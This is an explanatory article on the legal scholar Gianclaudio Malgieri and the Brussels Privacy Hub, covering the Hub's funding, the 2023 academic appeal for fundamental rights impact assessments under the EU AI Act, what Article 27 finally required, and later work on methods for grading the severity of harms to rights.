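# Gianclaudio Malgieri, the Brussels Privacy Hub and the EU AI Act

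## Who is Gianclaudio Malgieri, and what is the Brussels Privacy Hub?

Gianclaudio Malgieri is a legal scholar who works on data protection, artificial intelligence and fundamental rights in the European Union. He holds a chair at Maastricht University in the Netherlands and is honorary director of the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). He was a co-director of the Hub from 2021 to 2025, and taught at Leiden University for most of that time.

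Malgieri is known in the debate over the EU's AI Act mainly for an appeal he helped launch in 2023. In it, academics called for organisations to assess how a risky AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The Act now requires some organisations to carry out an assessment of this kind. Malgieri has since written about how to apply the Act and taken part in the dispute over its 2026 amendment.

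### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI mostly by use. It bans a few uses, including social scoring and systems that exploit a person's age, disability or poverty to push them into harmful behaviour. It classes a longer list as high-risk, including credit scoring, decisions on welfare benefits and the screening of job applicants, as well as AI in some products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and image generators fall under lighter rules, mostly about telling people that they are dealing with a machine or its output. The Act leaves most other uses alone. A separate chapter covers the large general-purpose models on which many products run.

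Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, describes the Act as a risk-based framework in which fundamental rights are central. This matches the Act's stated aims. But many of its mechanisms come from product safety law, where a manufacturer checks a toy or a lift before selling it. That model fits harm to rights badly, because such harm often depends less on the product than on who uses it and on whom.

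The Act therefore distinguishes between providers and deployers. Suppose a software company sells a city a system that flags welfare claims for possible fraud. The company is the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market. The city is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The company can measure how often the flags are wrong, but it knows far less about who claims benefits in that city, what happens to a family while officials investigate, or how hard it is to appeal.

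The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is meant to fill that gap. Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to carry one out, chiefly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before they first use a system, they must work out whom it will affect, how it could harm those people and what to do if it does.

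The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already requires a similar assessment, called a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), from any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. A DPIA starts from the data and a FRIA from the AI system, but the city in the example would probably have to do both, so it is fair to ask how much the newer FRIA adds.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. As usual with EU laws, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each settled on its own version. Negotiators from the three institutions worked out the final text in a closed negotiation called a trilogue, which took up the second half of 2023. Outsiders can compare the earlier versions with the final text, but they seldom learn why a particular clause survived, so it is hard to prove that any one scholar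 or campaign changed the law.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, has since changed the text again. Its AI part became law in July 2026 and, among other effects, defers high-risk obligations to December 2027, as CEPS notes in *Artificial intelligence conformity assessment in Ukraine* (2026).

### The Hub and its Symposium

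According to the Brussels Privacy Hub, Christopher Kuner and Paul De Hert founded it in 2014 as a platform for privacy research. Kuner combined his chair with work for the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. De Hert is a professor of criminal law and human rights at VUB. The Hub belongs to the university, and most of its members work in the law faculty's research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS). It is mainly a legal research centre, but it also draws on computer security, sociology and economics. Hielke Hijmans, who chaired the litigation chamber of the Belgian data protection authority, held a part-time affiliation with the Hub.

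De Hert also founded Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), according to Católica Law's *Paul De Hert*. CPDP is a yearly Brussels conference where academics, regulators, companies and campaigners debate digital policy. It is large for a specialist meeting. The nineteenth edition, in May 2026, had about 150 panels over three days, according to Digital Watch's *Europe's digital crossroads* (2026).

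The Hub conducts research, runs training and holds events. It also publishes working papers. The Cyber & Data Security Lab's *2025* lists two for that year, one of which answered a Commission call for evidence on data policy. The Hub's Summer Academy for Global Privacy Law teaches EU data law to a mixed professional audience over several days. The Hub also comments on bills while they are being negotiated. In December 2021, according to the news page of the Brussels Privacy Hub (2022), it published a report on the Council's first compromise text for the AI Act, finding "lights and shadows" and some gaps. Two months later, Malgieri represented the Hub at a European Parliament meeting on digital identity, the subject of another bill the Hub had written about.

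The Hub's best-known event is the Brussels Privacy Symposium, which it has held since 2016 with the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington-based non-profit. The 2021 edition was on AI regulation and drew more than 560 registrations. Malgieri moderated the keynote panel, whose speakers were two of the main people behind the AI Act: Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the law, and Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI.

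Vincenzo Tiani, who coordinates the Hub's programme and communications, was a second link to Benifei. He advised Benifei's office on AI and digital matters from 2022 to 2024, according to the speakers' biographies in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2026* (2026). Those years cover the whole trilogue. This is good evidence that the Hub had access to the Parliament's side, but it doesn't show what anyone did with that access, and an adviser with several employers did not necessarily represent the views of any one of them.

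The tenth Symposium, on 13 October 2026, gives a fair idea of who the Hub associates with. Speakers came from the Commission's AI Office, the European Data Protection Supervisor, Apple, Microsoft and the campaign group EDRi. Malgieri and Tiani ran a mock trilogue workshop, in which participants played the Parliament, the Council and the Commission and negotiated over the Digital Omnibus.

### From Pisa to Maastricht

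Malgieri earned law degrees in Pisa from the university in 2016 and the Sant'Anna School in 2017. researchportal.be's *Gianclaudio Malgieri* dates his first affiliation with the VUB in Brussels to September 2016. He was the Hub's training coordinator from 2018 to 2020 and defended his doctorate at the VUB in August 2020, according to LSTS's *Gianclaudio Malgieri*. In his thesis, he examined who the GDPR's "data subject" is and, in particular, what makes some data subjects vulnerable, a question he has continued to work on. He then became an associate professor at EDHEC Business School in Lille.

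In September 2021 the Hub announced that Malgieri would replace De Hert as co-director from October. De Hert had become vice-dean of the law faculty and was stepping back. Kuner stayed on but was preparing to retire, and said Malgieri would help the Hub pass to a new generation of leaders. Kuner's time as director ended in 2023, according to The Org's *Christopher Kuner*. By then Malgieri had left Lille for Leiden, where his news list goes back to 2022.

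Malgieri went from co-director to honorary director in 2025, but no announcement gives the exact date. He was still billed as co-director in May, and the 14 October programme in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2025* (2025) listed him as honorary director. Conference biographies are often out of date, so the change could have happened somewhat earlier than these two dates suggest.

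It is also unclear what the title involves. Leiden's profile of Malgieri and CPDP's *Gianclaudio Malgieri* both use it without explanation. It looks like a courtesy to a former director who remains active, and is probably not a management post. He gave the closing remarks for the Hub at the 2025 Symposium, but Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon opened the day as co-director. By October 2026 the Hub had two co-directors, Stalla-Bourdillon and Barbara Lazarotto.

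Stalla-Bourdillon is a professor of IT law at the VUB who previously held a chair at Southampton. She edited the journal *Computer Law and Security Review* for almost a decade, according to CPDP's *Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon*. Malgieri is the journal's managing editor. Lazarotto, a postdoctoral researcher at the VUB, is also executive director of CPDP. These overlapping roles matter when measuring influence, because an idea that appears at the Hub, at CPDP and in the journal has not necessarily persuaded three separate audiences.

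Malgieri moved from Leiden to Maastricht University in 2026. Leiden still listed him as an associate professor in May, and he was at Maastricht by the October Symposium. Maastricht announced his full professorship in *Gianclaudio Malgieri appointed Professor of AI, Data Governance and Fundamental Rights*. His chair is in the university's European Centre on Privacy and Cybersecurity. He is to teach AI and data regulation there, up to an advanced master's for professionals, and build a research programme on fundamental rights with particular attention to vulnerability and imbalances of power.

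### Leiden and the commentary

Malgieri sat on the board of eLaw, the Center for Law and Digital Technologies at Leiden University's law school. He also led RESOCIAL, a Dutch project on vulnerability and social media. His Leiden profile lists his research and teaching fields as digital rights, data protection, AI regulation, the right to an explanation of AI decisions, and consumer protection in digital markets. The news items on his profile include an eLaw summer school on regulating AI in the EU digital market.

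Malgieri had studied impact assessments before the AI Act made them topical. In 2021 he and Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, published an article on algorithmic impact assessments under the GDPR. He therefore already knew the older instrument when he campaigned for a new one in the 2023 appeal.

The largest work from his Leiden years is *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act: A Thematic Commentary*, which Hart published in 2026. A legal commentary explains what a law's provisions mean and how they fit together, and a thematic one is organized by topic instead of article by article. Malgieri edited it with Gloria González Fuster, Alessandro Mantelero and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna. González Fuster directs LSTS, which houses the Hub at the VUB, and Zanfir-Fortuna is a vice-president of the Future of Privacy Forum, so half of the editors come from the two institutions behind the Symposium.

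He wrote the opening chapter, on the Act's objectives, and a later one on how the Act fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. With Kaminski he wrote the chapter on Article 86, which lets people ask a deployer for an explanation when certain high-risk systems have contributed to a decision that seriously affects them. Lawyers and judges may well consult such a book where the Act is unclear, which is often the case because the law is so new, but the book is not legally binding. Its publication alone doesn't show that it has influence, though a court or regulator adopting one of its readings would be evidence of that.

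### The Commission's ethics expert

Several of Malgieri's biographies call him an "External Ethics Expert of the European Commission". In this role, he checks research projects that seek or receive EU money. LSTS describes the work as assessing the ethics and data protection of research proposals, and Leiden lists the programmes as Horizon, the EU's main research fund, and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. According to the Hub, the role is with the Research Executive Agency, which manages EU research grants. An expert of this kind might object, for example, that a project plans to collect health data without a proper basis. None of these descriptions includes a role in drafting the AI Act, interpreting it for the Commission or enforcing it.

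### Who pays for the Hub

According to the archived website that the Brussels Privacy Hub used until May 2022, most members drew all or part of their salaries from the VUB. The rest of the Hub's income came from research projects, private donations and paid training, including a programme for lawyers at Deloitte in Amsterdam. The Hub wrote that its largest private donor "has been, and remains, Google".

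The page that describes Google as the Hub's largest private donor still lists De Hert and Kuner as the board of directors, so at least part of it predates October 2021, when Malgieri took over from De Hert. It shows that Google was the largest private donor in the Hub's early years, but not whether this was still true in 2023, when the appeal went out. The page gives no amounts for any year, and no later figures have been found.

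Google develops AI systems and holds a lot of personal data, so it has a direct interest in how strict the AI Act and the GDPR are. A centre that depends on such a donor might criticise it less, or might gradually favour research questions that the donor does not mind. To address this, the Hub accepts donations only as unrestricted gifts. Where a funder sponsors a particular activity, a contract guarantees academic independence, and the university's legal department reviews and signs it. The Hub refuses grants that would limit its research and says that it is open about its funding sources.

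Under a further rule for the Symposium, sponsors have no role in organising the programme, though they may show their materials in the coffee breaks and their employees can still appear on the programme. In 2026, two employees of Microsoft, the platinum sponsor, led the workshop on AI agents. The head of privacy at Prosus, an internet group and the gold sponsor, was on the opening panel. Critics of the industry also spoke at the event, and the sponsorship may go to the Future of Privacy Forum rather than the Hub.

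There is some evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a donor's money buys favourable public statements. In January 2022, while the Hub's site still named Google as its largest private donor, Malgieri told *The Washington Post* that under the Digital Services Act things would "not be based on what Big Tech decides to do". A donor's effect on the choice of research topics would be much harder to see. The Hub's rules allow outside money to pay for salaries and doctoral posts as well as catering and speakers' travel, and the page doesn't show how much Google gave or which of these its gifts were paying for.

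## What did the 2023 academic appeal ask for, and what did the law deliver?

On 12 September 2023, three months into the trilogue on the AI Act, the Brussels Privacy Hub published an open letter to the negotiators. Malgieri had launched it with Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Politecnico di Torino, and Vincenzo Tiani of the Hub. In June the Parliament had added Article 29a to the Act, which would require deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The signatories wanted the negotiators to keep and strengthen the article.

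The academics got part of what they wanted. Article 27 of the final Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but only from public bodies and some private companies, and the people affected have no right to take part in the assessment.

### Who signed

*Norma UE su AI, “appello urgente per una solida valutazione d’impatto”* (Malgieri, Mantelero and Tiani, 2023) published the letter with about 100 signatures. *Brussels Privacy Hub and Over 100 Academics Sign Appeal* (Werner, 2023) put the number at over 130 by 15 September, and the Italian news agency ANSA reported more than 150 on 27 September.

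Most of the signatories were law professors who work on data protection or technology. About a dozen computer scientists joined them, along with some philosophers and social scientists. The best known was probably Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Niels van Dijk also signed, according to d.pia.Lab, the VUB laboratory on impact assessments that he directs.

Many of the signatories came from Malgieri's own network. Nine people on the first list, himself included, had a Leiden affiliation. Both founders of the Hub signed, as did Stalla-Bourdillon, two professors from Malgieri's former business school and his co-author Margot Kaminski. But the list extended well beyond his colleagues, with scholars across Europe, from Dublin to the Aegean, and in the United States and Australia.

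### What they asked for

The signatories wanted a mandatory FRIA for public and private users of AI alike. It was to rest on four pillars:

1. clear parameters for assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights;
2. meaningful public summaries of the results;
3. participation of the people affected, especially those in a position of vulnerability;
4. involvement of independent public authorities in the assessment, in audits, or in both.

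The first pillar is the vaguest. The letter contains no list of parameters, though its authors promised a more detailed report within days.

The signatories argued that private companies had to be included because their systems can damage people's rights as much as a government's can, and because common rules would put all organisations on an equal footing. They also wanted the FRIA coordinated with the assessments companies already had to carry out under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. They believed a clear and consistent framework would save companies time and money.

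They proposed dividing the work between providers and deployers. The provider would assess its product across all its potential uses, and the deployer would add an analysis of its own context and purpose. The burden on each would depend on how much risk it introduced and how much power it had to manage that risk.

The signatories wanted FRIAs only for high-risk AI systems, although Holistic AI's *EU AI Act* (2023) reported that they wanted them for all AI systems. The error is understandable, because the letter's main demand refers to institutions "using AI technologies" and leaves out the word "high-risk". But the same sentence asks for the adoption of the Parliament's provision, which applied only to high-risk systems, and the signatories later describe the FRIA as dealing with the effects of high-risk systems. The Hub's own announcement, which Tafani (2023) circulated in *Urgent appeal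 to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*, also describes the Parliament's FRIA as limited to high-risk AI and calls for keeping that version.

### The case against

Industry had been arguing against the FRIA since before the Parliament voted on it. In March 2023 the German and French trade associations, Bitkom and Numeum, warned against "doubling requirements" in a joint letter, *Progress on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). They argued that the Commission's draft already required providers to manage risks and check their data, and required users to act when they noticed a risk. A user who changed a system's purpose would also become a provider and take on a provider's duties, so on this view a FRIA was unnecessary.

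The most direct attack on the FRIA came a month after the academics' letter, in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (2023). DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Google had been the Hub's largest private donor. The association called the FRIA well-intentioned but "merely duplicative" and asked the negotiators to reject it. It argued that providers would already have assessed the risks, that the exercise made little sense for many industrial and business-to-business systems, and that it overlapped with the DPIA. If the negotiators kept the FRIA, DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to be able to combine the two assessments.

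Another concern, noted in Wolters Kluwer's *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (2023), was that many organisations might be unable to understand a high-risk system fully, let alone work out its effect on a catalogue of rights. Critics, including the Council, feared that the extra work would deter companies from using AI in Europe.

Other industry letters that autumn were less specific. Fifteen associations signed BVDW's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) on 29 September, complaining of red tape and of overlap with the GDPR and other laws. DOT Europe (2023), which represents large internet companies, made similar complaints on 23 October. Neither letter mentions FRIAs, while both discuss general-purpose models and the list of high-risk uses at length, so the FRIA was probably not the industry's main concern by then.

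### The reply

In reply to concerns about duplication, the academics wrote that existing assessments were narrower and that a FRIA would complement them by covering the whole range of rights that a high-risk system can affect. The Parliament's text already provided for organisations that had to do both kinds of assessment.

Lawrence-Archer (2023) had made the case in more detail a month earlier, in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*. He is a lawyer at AWO, a firm that specialises in data rights, and wrote the opinion for a client. The campaign group Avaaz, which wanted FRIAs in the Act, hosts it on its website. He was therefore arguing for one side, but readers can check his reasoning against the legal texts.

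He first argued that the GDPR requires a DPIA only where someone processes personal data. A police force that uses anonymised crime statistics to decide where to send patrols may send more and more officers to neighbourhoods it already polices heavily, but it owes no DPIA because the system processes no personal data. He also argued that even when a DPIA is compulsory, organisations tend to concentrate on data security. He cited guidance from the French, Dutch and Irish authorities in which the examples are mostly leaks and unauthorised access. He conceded that he could not prove how organisations treat other rights in practice, because they rarely publish their DPIAs.

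His second point concerned the duties of providers. The same software for predicting how good someone is at solving problems could set the starting level in an online game or filter applicants for government jobs, and only the deployer knows which use is intended.

The argument about context seems right, and DIGITALEUROPE partly accepted it. Elsewhere in the same paper, it argued for lighter duties for developers of general-purpose models because risks depend on the use and deployers understand the final use better. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that a deployer's own assessment is unnecessary because the provider has already done one.

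The argument about personal data is sound too, but some of Lawrence-Archer's examples don't support it. He names a safety component in personal watercraft as one high-risk system that might escape a DPIA, but the Parliament's FRIA would not have covered it either, because Article 29a applied only to the Act's list of high-risk uses and not to AI in regulated products. It is also doubtful whether his examples of a navigation app and of rail fares that rise with demand were on that list. The gap between the two assessments was real but narrower than his opinion suggests.

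Supporters of the FRIA also disagreed about how much to expect of providers. Malgieri and colleagues wanted them to consider all potential uses of a product, but Lawrence-Archer thought it "completely unrealistic" to demand this for general-purpose systems.

None of this shows whether the benefit was worth the cost. Avaaz (2023) polled 800 people working in small and medium-sized Spanish businesses and reported that about 85% favoured legal requirements for such assessments. But only a third of them were using or developing AI, and employees who favour the assessments would not necessarily have to pay for them.

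### What the law delivered

By November 2023 the Council accepted that the Act would contain some kind of FRIA, and the argument was over how extensive it should be. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Council had proposed three options, all limited to public authorities. The Council justified this limit by saying that a separate law on corporate due diligence would impose similar duties on companies.

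On 24 November, the Council's Spanish Presidency set out a compromise in a note to the member states' ambassadors (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It proposed a "light version" for public bodies and for private companies that provide services of general interest. Deployers would look only at matters that other legal duties did not cover and risks that the provider had not dealt with. The Parliament had wanted deployers to give outside bodies six weeks to comment, but the Presidency suggested a form sent to the authorities instead.

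The table compares the Parliament's clause and the letter with the article that became law.

| | Parliament's Article 29a (June 2023) | The letter (September 2023) | Article 27 as adopted (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All deployers of listed high-risk systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public and private users | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance; same exception |
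| Content | Purpose, time and place of use; people affected; legality; impact on rights; risks to vulnerable groups; environmental harm; plan to reduce harm; governance and redress | Clear parameters, without a list; the deployer's context on top of the provider's general assessment | Process, period and frequency of use; people affected; specific risks to them; human oversight; measures if harm occurs, including complaints |
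| Participation | Duty to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, with six weeks for replies; smaller firms exempt | Participation of affected people, especially the vulnerable | No duty; Recital 96 encourages it |
| Authorities | Notice to the supervisory authority; input from equality, consumer and data protection bodies | A role in the assessment, in audits, or in both | Notice of the results to the market surveillance authority |
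| Publication | Summary from public authorities and the largest platforms | Meaningful public summaries | Summary from public authorities only, in an EU database |
| Link to the DPIA | Both together, with the DPIA published as an addendum | Coordination | The FRIA complements the DPIA |
| Risks the deployer cannot reduce | Duty not to use the system | No separate demand | No equivalent |

The law fell furthest short of the appeal on private companies. Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the adopted wording, which covers "private entities providing public services". Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples. A private school or hospital may therefore have to do a FRIA, and a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must do one. A retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have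 to, although the Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk. The Parliament's text would have required one.

The appeal achieved almost nothing on participation. Under Recital 96, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own, so a deployer can comply without consulting anyone. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), Mantelero also concluded that the Act, like the GDPR, gives participation too little attention.

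The law kept public summaries, though not in Article 27. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database and, under Annex VIII, include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty, go into a non-public section and leave out the summary. Private deployers don't have to publish anything, so the bank's customers may never see the results it sends to the market surveillance authority.

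The authority's role is also weaker than the signatories wanted. It receives the results, on a template the AI Office must develop, but Article 27 does not require it to take part in or audit the assessment.

The final text is still stronger than the Presidency's compromise in some respects. It adds credit scoring and insurance, and it requires deployers to consider the risks to everyone the system is likely to affect, where the Presidency's draft referred only to vulnerable people. So the Parliament seems to have regained some protections in the last two weeks of the talks.

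### Did the letter make a difference?

The appeal cannot be the reason the Act contains a FRIA, because EU legislators were already considering one before the appeal was made. The Parliament's lead negotiators were discussing one in January 2023, according to Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of a fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Parliament adopted its text in June, and in July the Council was considering whether it could accept a modified version, according to Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request*.

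The idea dates back to at least 2021, when the Dutch government published a method for assessing how algorithms affect fundamental rights. Janneke Gerards and Mirko Tobias Schäfer of Utrecht University, who both helped write it, later signed the letter.

The letter more plausibly helped the Parliament hold its position in the autumn. But many other groups were making similar demands. Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* demanded that all public and private deployers publish a FRIA and involve affected people. More than 60 groups asked for FRIAs on all high-risk systems, in line with Article 29a, in *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, a September 2023 open letter published by Amnesty International. In October Amnesty International (2023) and others urged Benifei and his fellow lead negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, to resist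 any dilution. Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, warned in November that the talks were weakening the proposal. Because so many groups asked for nearly the same thing, nobody can tell from the text of the law how much effect one letter had.

Testimony from a negotiator would be better evidence, but no public statement crediting the appeal has come to light. The closest is the Presidency's note of 24 November, in which it told member states that some form of FRIA was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with the Parliament. It also described the issue as closely linked to the talks on banned uses and on exceptions for the police. This looks like ordinary bargaining between institutions, and the Presidency did not mention academics or campaigners in its explanation.

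Tiani, one of the letter's initiators, worked for Benifei's office and so had a route to the Parliament's negotiating team. But Benifei's side already wanted the FRIA, so the letter may have given him outside support without changing his mind. There is no sign that it changed the Council's position.

The letter probably had a small effect at most. It gave the Parliament's negotiators a long list of experts to cite, but the Council still obtained most of the cuts it wanted. Mantelero (2025) described the implementation of the FRIA as unfinished and called for a more coherent framework.

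### A licence instead of an assessment

Malgieri's own position went well beyond the letter. A FRIA leaves the decision with the deployer. Under Article 27, a city that finds a serious risk in its welfare software can go ahead without anyone's permission, as long as it writes down what it will do if the harm occurs and informs the authority.

In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), a working paper of the Hub, Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, argued that high-risk AI should need permission. They proposed that high-risk models be presumed unlawful unless the developer proves that its system is not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate.

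Malgieri and Pasquale developed the idea in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), which appeared online that November, a month before the final trilogue, and in a 2024 journal volume. They argued that regulators had relied too heavily on acting after harm had occurred, whereas a licence would require checks beforehand. Many of the resulting problems were foreseeable, they wrote, and the vulnerable people who suffered from them often had little or no recourse.

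Under a licensing system, the developer would carry the burden of proof, and the product would stay off the market without a good enough justification. Under Article 27, the deployer carries out the FRIA, and a poor result does not in itself block the system. The Parliament's version fell in between, because a deployer with no plan to reduce the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. The Act does require providers to check high-risk systems before selling them, but for most of the listed uses they do this check themselves.

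The obvious objection to licensing is that regulators could not handle the workload. The Parliament had proposed a much milder procedure, in which providers who thought their listed system posed no significant risk would notify the authorities and wait up to three months for an objection. DIGITALEUROPE predicted that this would lead to hundreds of notifications a month and delays of up to a year. Its members stood to benefit from a high estimate, but regulators would have to do much more work per system to issue a licence than to review a notification.

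Malgieri and Pasquale had anticipated some of this in their 2022 paper, conceding that their standard might seem unworkable when firms of all sizes were already using AI. They suggested starting with the most troubling practices of the largest firms and extending the rule gradually, if at all, to smaller firms and less threatening uses. That would make the workload more manageable, but it conflicts somewhat with their concern for vulnerable people. A small contractor can build the software that decides who loses a welfare benefit, and at first this approach would let the contractor keep selling it without a licence.

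## What has he done since the AI Act was adopted?

Since the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, Malgieri has worked on methods for carrying out FRIAs and has opposed the Digital Omnibus, whose AI part amended the Act in July 2026. The work on methods had not led to an official template by that summer. Most of the Omnibus changes he objected to became law, though the negotiators softened two of them. The duty to carry out a FRIA now starts on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

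### A draft method for the AI Office

Article 27 lists what a FRIA must contain but doesn't explain how to judge whether a harm is serious. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, must supply a template for deployers to fill in. On 21 May 2025 the Hub ran a workshop at CPDP to help shape the template, together with the Danish Institute for Human Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation in The Hague.

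According to CPDP's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the AI Act*, a coalition of campaign groups, academics and human rights institutions was to present a draft method for these assessments at the conference. Small groups would then test whether it helped deployers, especially public bodies, rate how severe and likely a harm was. Malgieri hosted the session with Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute. The programme lists the AI Office among the participants, but it is an announcement, so it doesn't include the Office's response to the draft.

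Malgieri was already well known at CPDP and has spoken at its Data Protection Day. On the opening night of the 2024 conference, CAIDP Europe, an AI policy group, gave him its Policy Leader in AI award, which Leiden University lists as the prize for scholars. The award is a sign of his standing among specialists, but it isn't evidence that he has affected the law.

The official template was late. Regulia's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, a vendor's guide from spring 2026, noted that the AI Office had not published it, and Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template* described it as still in development that summer. Both companies have a commercial interest in the lack of an official template, but their account is consistent with the July amendment, which rewrote the AI Office's instructions for the template. The Office must now develop a questionnaire, with an automated tool, that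 helps deployers comply "in a simplified manner".

Deployers send the completed form to the market surveillance authority, so if it has no question about whom they consulted, the authority may never find out.

The amendment also lets deployers copy relevant parts of a DPIA into the FRIA or refer to them. This partly gives both the academics and DIGITALEUROPE what they wanted, and it should save work. But if DPIAs concentrate on data security, as Lawrence-Archer argued, some deployers will copy in an assessment that is narrower than the FRIA requires.

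### How to judge the severity of a harm

Three months before the workshop, Malgieri and Cristiana Santos, a law scholar at Utrecht University, set out their own method in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (2025). They start from the problem that lawyers usually ask whether someone has violated a right, while anyone assessing an impact has to judge how bad it would be. Existing methods tend to define severity as "gravity", "intensity" or "magnitude", which are little more than synonyms.

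Malgieri and Santos extend this criticism to the work of Mantelero, who launched the 2023 appeal with Malgieri. Mantelero judges severity by the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it. They accept both elements but think assessors need more concrete guidance.

Their answer is to grade interferences with a right by seriousness and leave the courts to decide, yes or no, whether the right was violated. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them in the crowd is more serious, filming them in their living room more serious still, and filming them on the toilet close to the most serious. A court might find a violation only towards the end of that scale. In a 2020 judgment on the retention of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice also described the seriousness of an interference as something to measure.

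The assessor first identifies a legal rule that protects the right and that the system might break, such as a provision of the GDPR or of an anti-discrimination directive. The assessor then examines the possible breach in three ways.

The first is objective. The assessor considers whether the law itself treats this kind of breach as serious, for instance by setting higher fines, and whether the organisation holds power over the people concerned, as an employer or a public authority does. The assessor also considers how long the breach would last, how widely it would spread, whether anyone could undo it and whether it would break several rules at once. Malgieri and Santos warn that the last test can mislead. For example, a company that fails to tell people they can withdraw consent may break four GDPR articles that all express the same duty.

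The second is perception, or how society at large, the affected groups and the affected individuals see the breach. Before a system is in use, nobody knows exactly whom it will harm, so the assessor has to work with a sample of people it could affect.

The third is the practical effect on people's lives, including lost money and time, the number of people harmed, damage to health or social standing, and how far their earlier situation could be restored.

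Malgieri and Santos rate each parameter low, medium or high. They give no formula for combining the ratings because they want a person to judge the case as a whole. They leave out the organisation's intentions, which they consider relevant to fines but not to severity. They also leave out likelihood, arguing that one has to know what the harm is before estimating its probability, and that methods for estimating probability are better developed. A deployer would still have to assess likelihood, since the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

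This example is invented. A city wants to screen 20,000 welfare claims a year with software that flags 1,000 of them for possible fraud. The city would stop payments during each investigation, which takes eight weeks on average. In a trial, the software flags claimants from ethnic minorities twice as often as others, although investigators find no more fraud among them. Using the software could breach the EU ban on ethnic discrimination in social protection.

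| Part of the test | Parameter | What the city finds | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Power over the people concerned | Claimants depend on the city for their income | High |
| Objective | Duration | The problem recurs every year | High |
| Objective | Scope | One city, but every claim | Medium |
| Perception | Society | Most residents support fraud checks | Low |
| Perception | Affected groups | Minority organisations say the city treats their members as suspects | High |
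| Practical effects | Money | Eight weeks without benefits | High |
| Practical effects | Reversibility | Back pay replaces the money but not a home lost over unpaid rent | High |

The city would probably rate the severity as high overall. If it then decided to keep paying people during investigations, the last two ratings would fall, but the software would still single out minorities, so the city would have to correct that too or give up the system. A single overall score could have hidden the fact that only some of the ratings fell.

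### Should anyone rate harms to rights at all?

Many human rights scholars distrust such ratings. A right is supposed to set a limit, and once officials can call a breach "medium", they may start to weigh it against savings. Niels van Dijk, who later signed the 2023 appeal, warned with two colleagues in 2015 that merging risks with rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways.

Malgieri and Santos reply that they measure only interferences that may lead to a violation, not violations themselves. They add that EU law already requires organisations to assess these risks, and that the assessments are meaningless without usable criteria. Their method is also more cautious than some others. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, for example, presents a tool called FRIAct that calculates a numerical score for an AI system's risk to each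 right.

The reply works well for privacy, which is what the scale from staring to filming is about, because the law tolerates a good deal of minor interference with it. The reply is less convincing for discrimination, because the city's software either puts minorities at an unjustified disadvantage or it doesn't, and a "low" rating would not make such a disadvantage acceptable.

The ratings also have no fixed weights, so a city keen on the software could look at the same table and settle on "medium". And the method starts from a legal rule that the system might break. The police patrols in Lawrence-Archer's example, guided by anonymised crime statistics, may break no specific rule, yet they are the kind of harm campaigners wanted the FRIA to catch. Malgieri and Santos do say that their list of parameters is not exhaustive, so an assessor could add to it.

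### What makes participation meaningful

The ratings for affected groups depend on the quality of the consultation behind them, and Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consult anyone. In *Impacted stakeholder participation in AI and data governance* (2025), Kaminski and Malgieri examine laws that do bring affected people into decisions about AI and data. They describe a shift in privacy law, which has long centred on the individual, towards group harms and group rights. An error rate that looks tolerable for any one claimant may be serious for a neighbourhood where the city investigates every third household.

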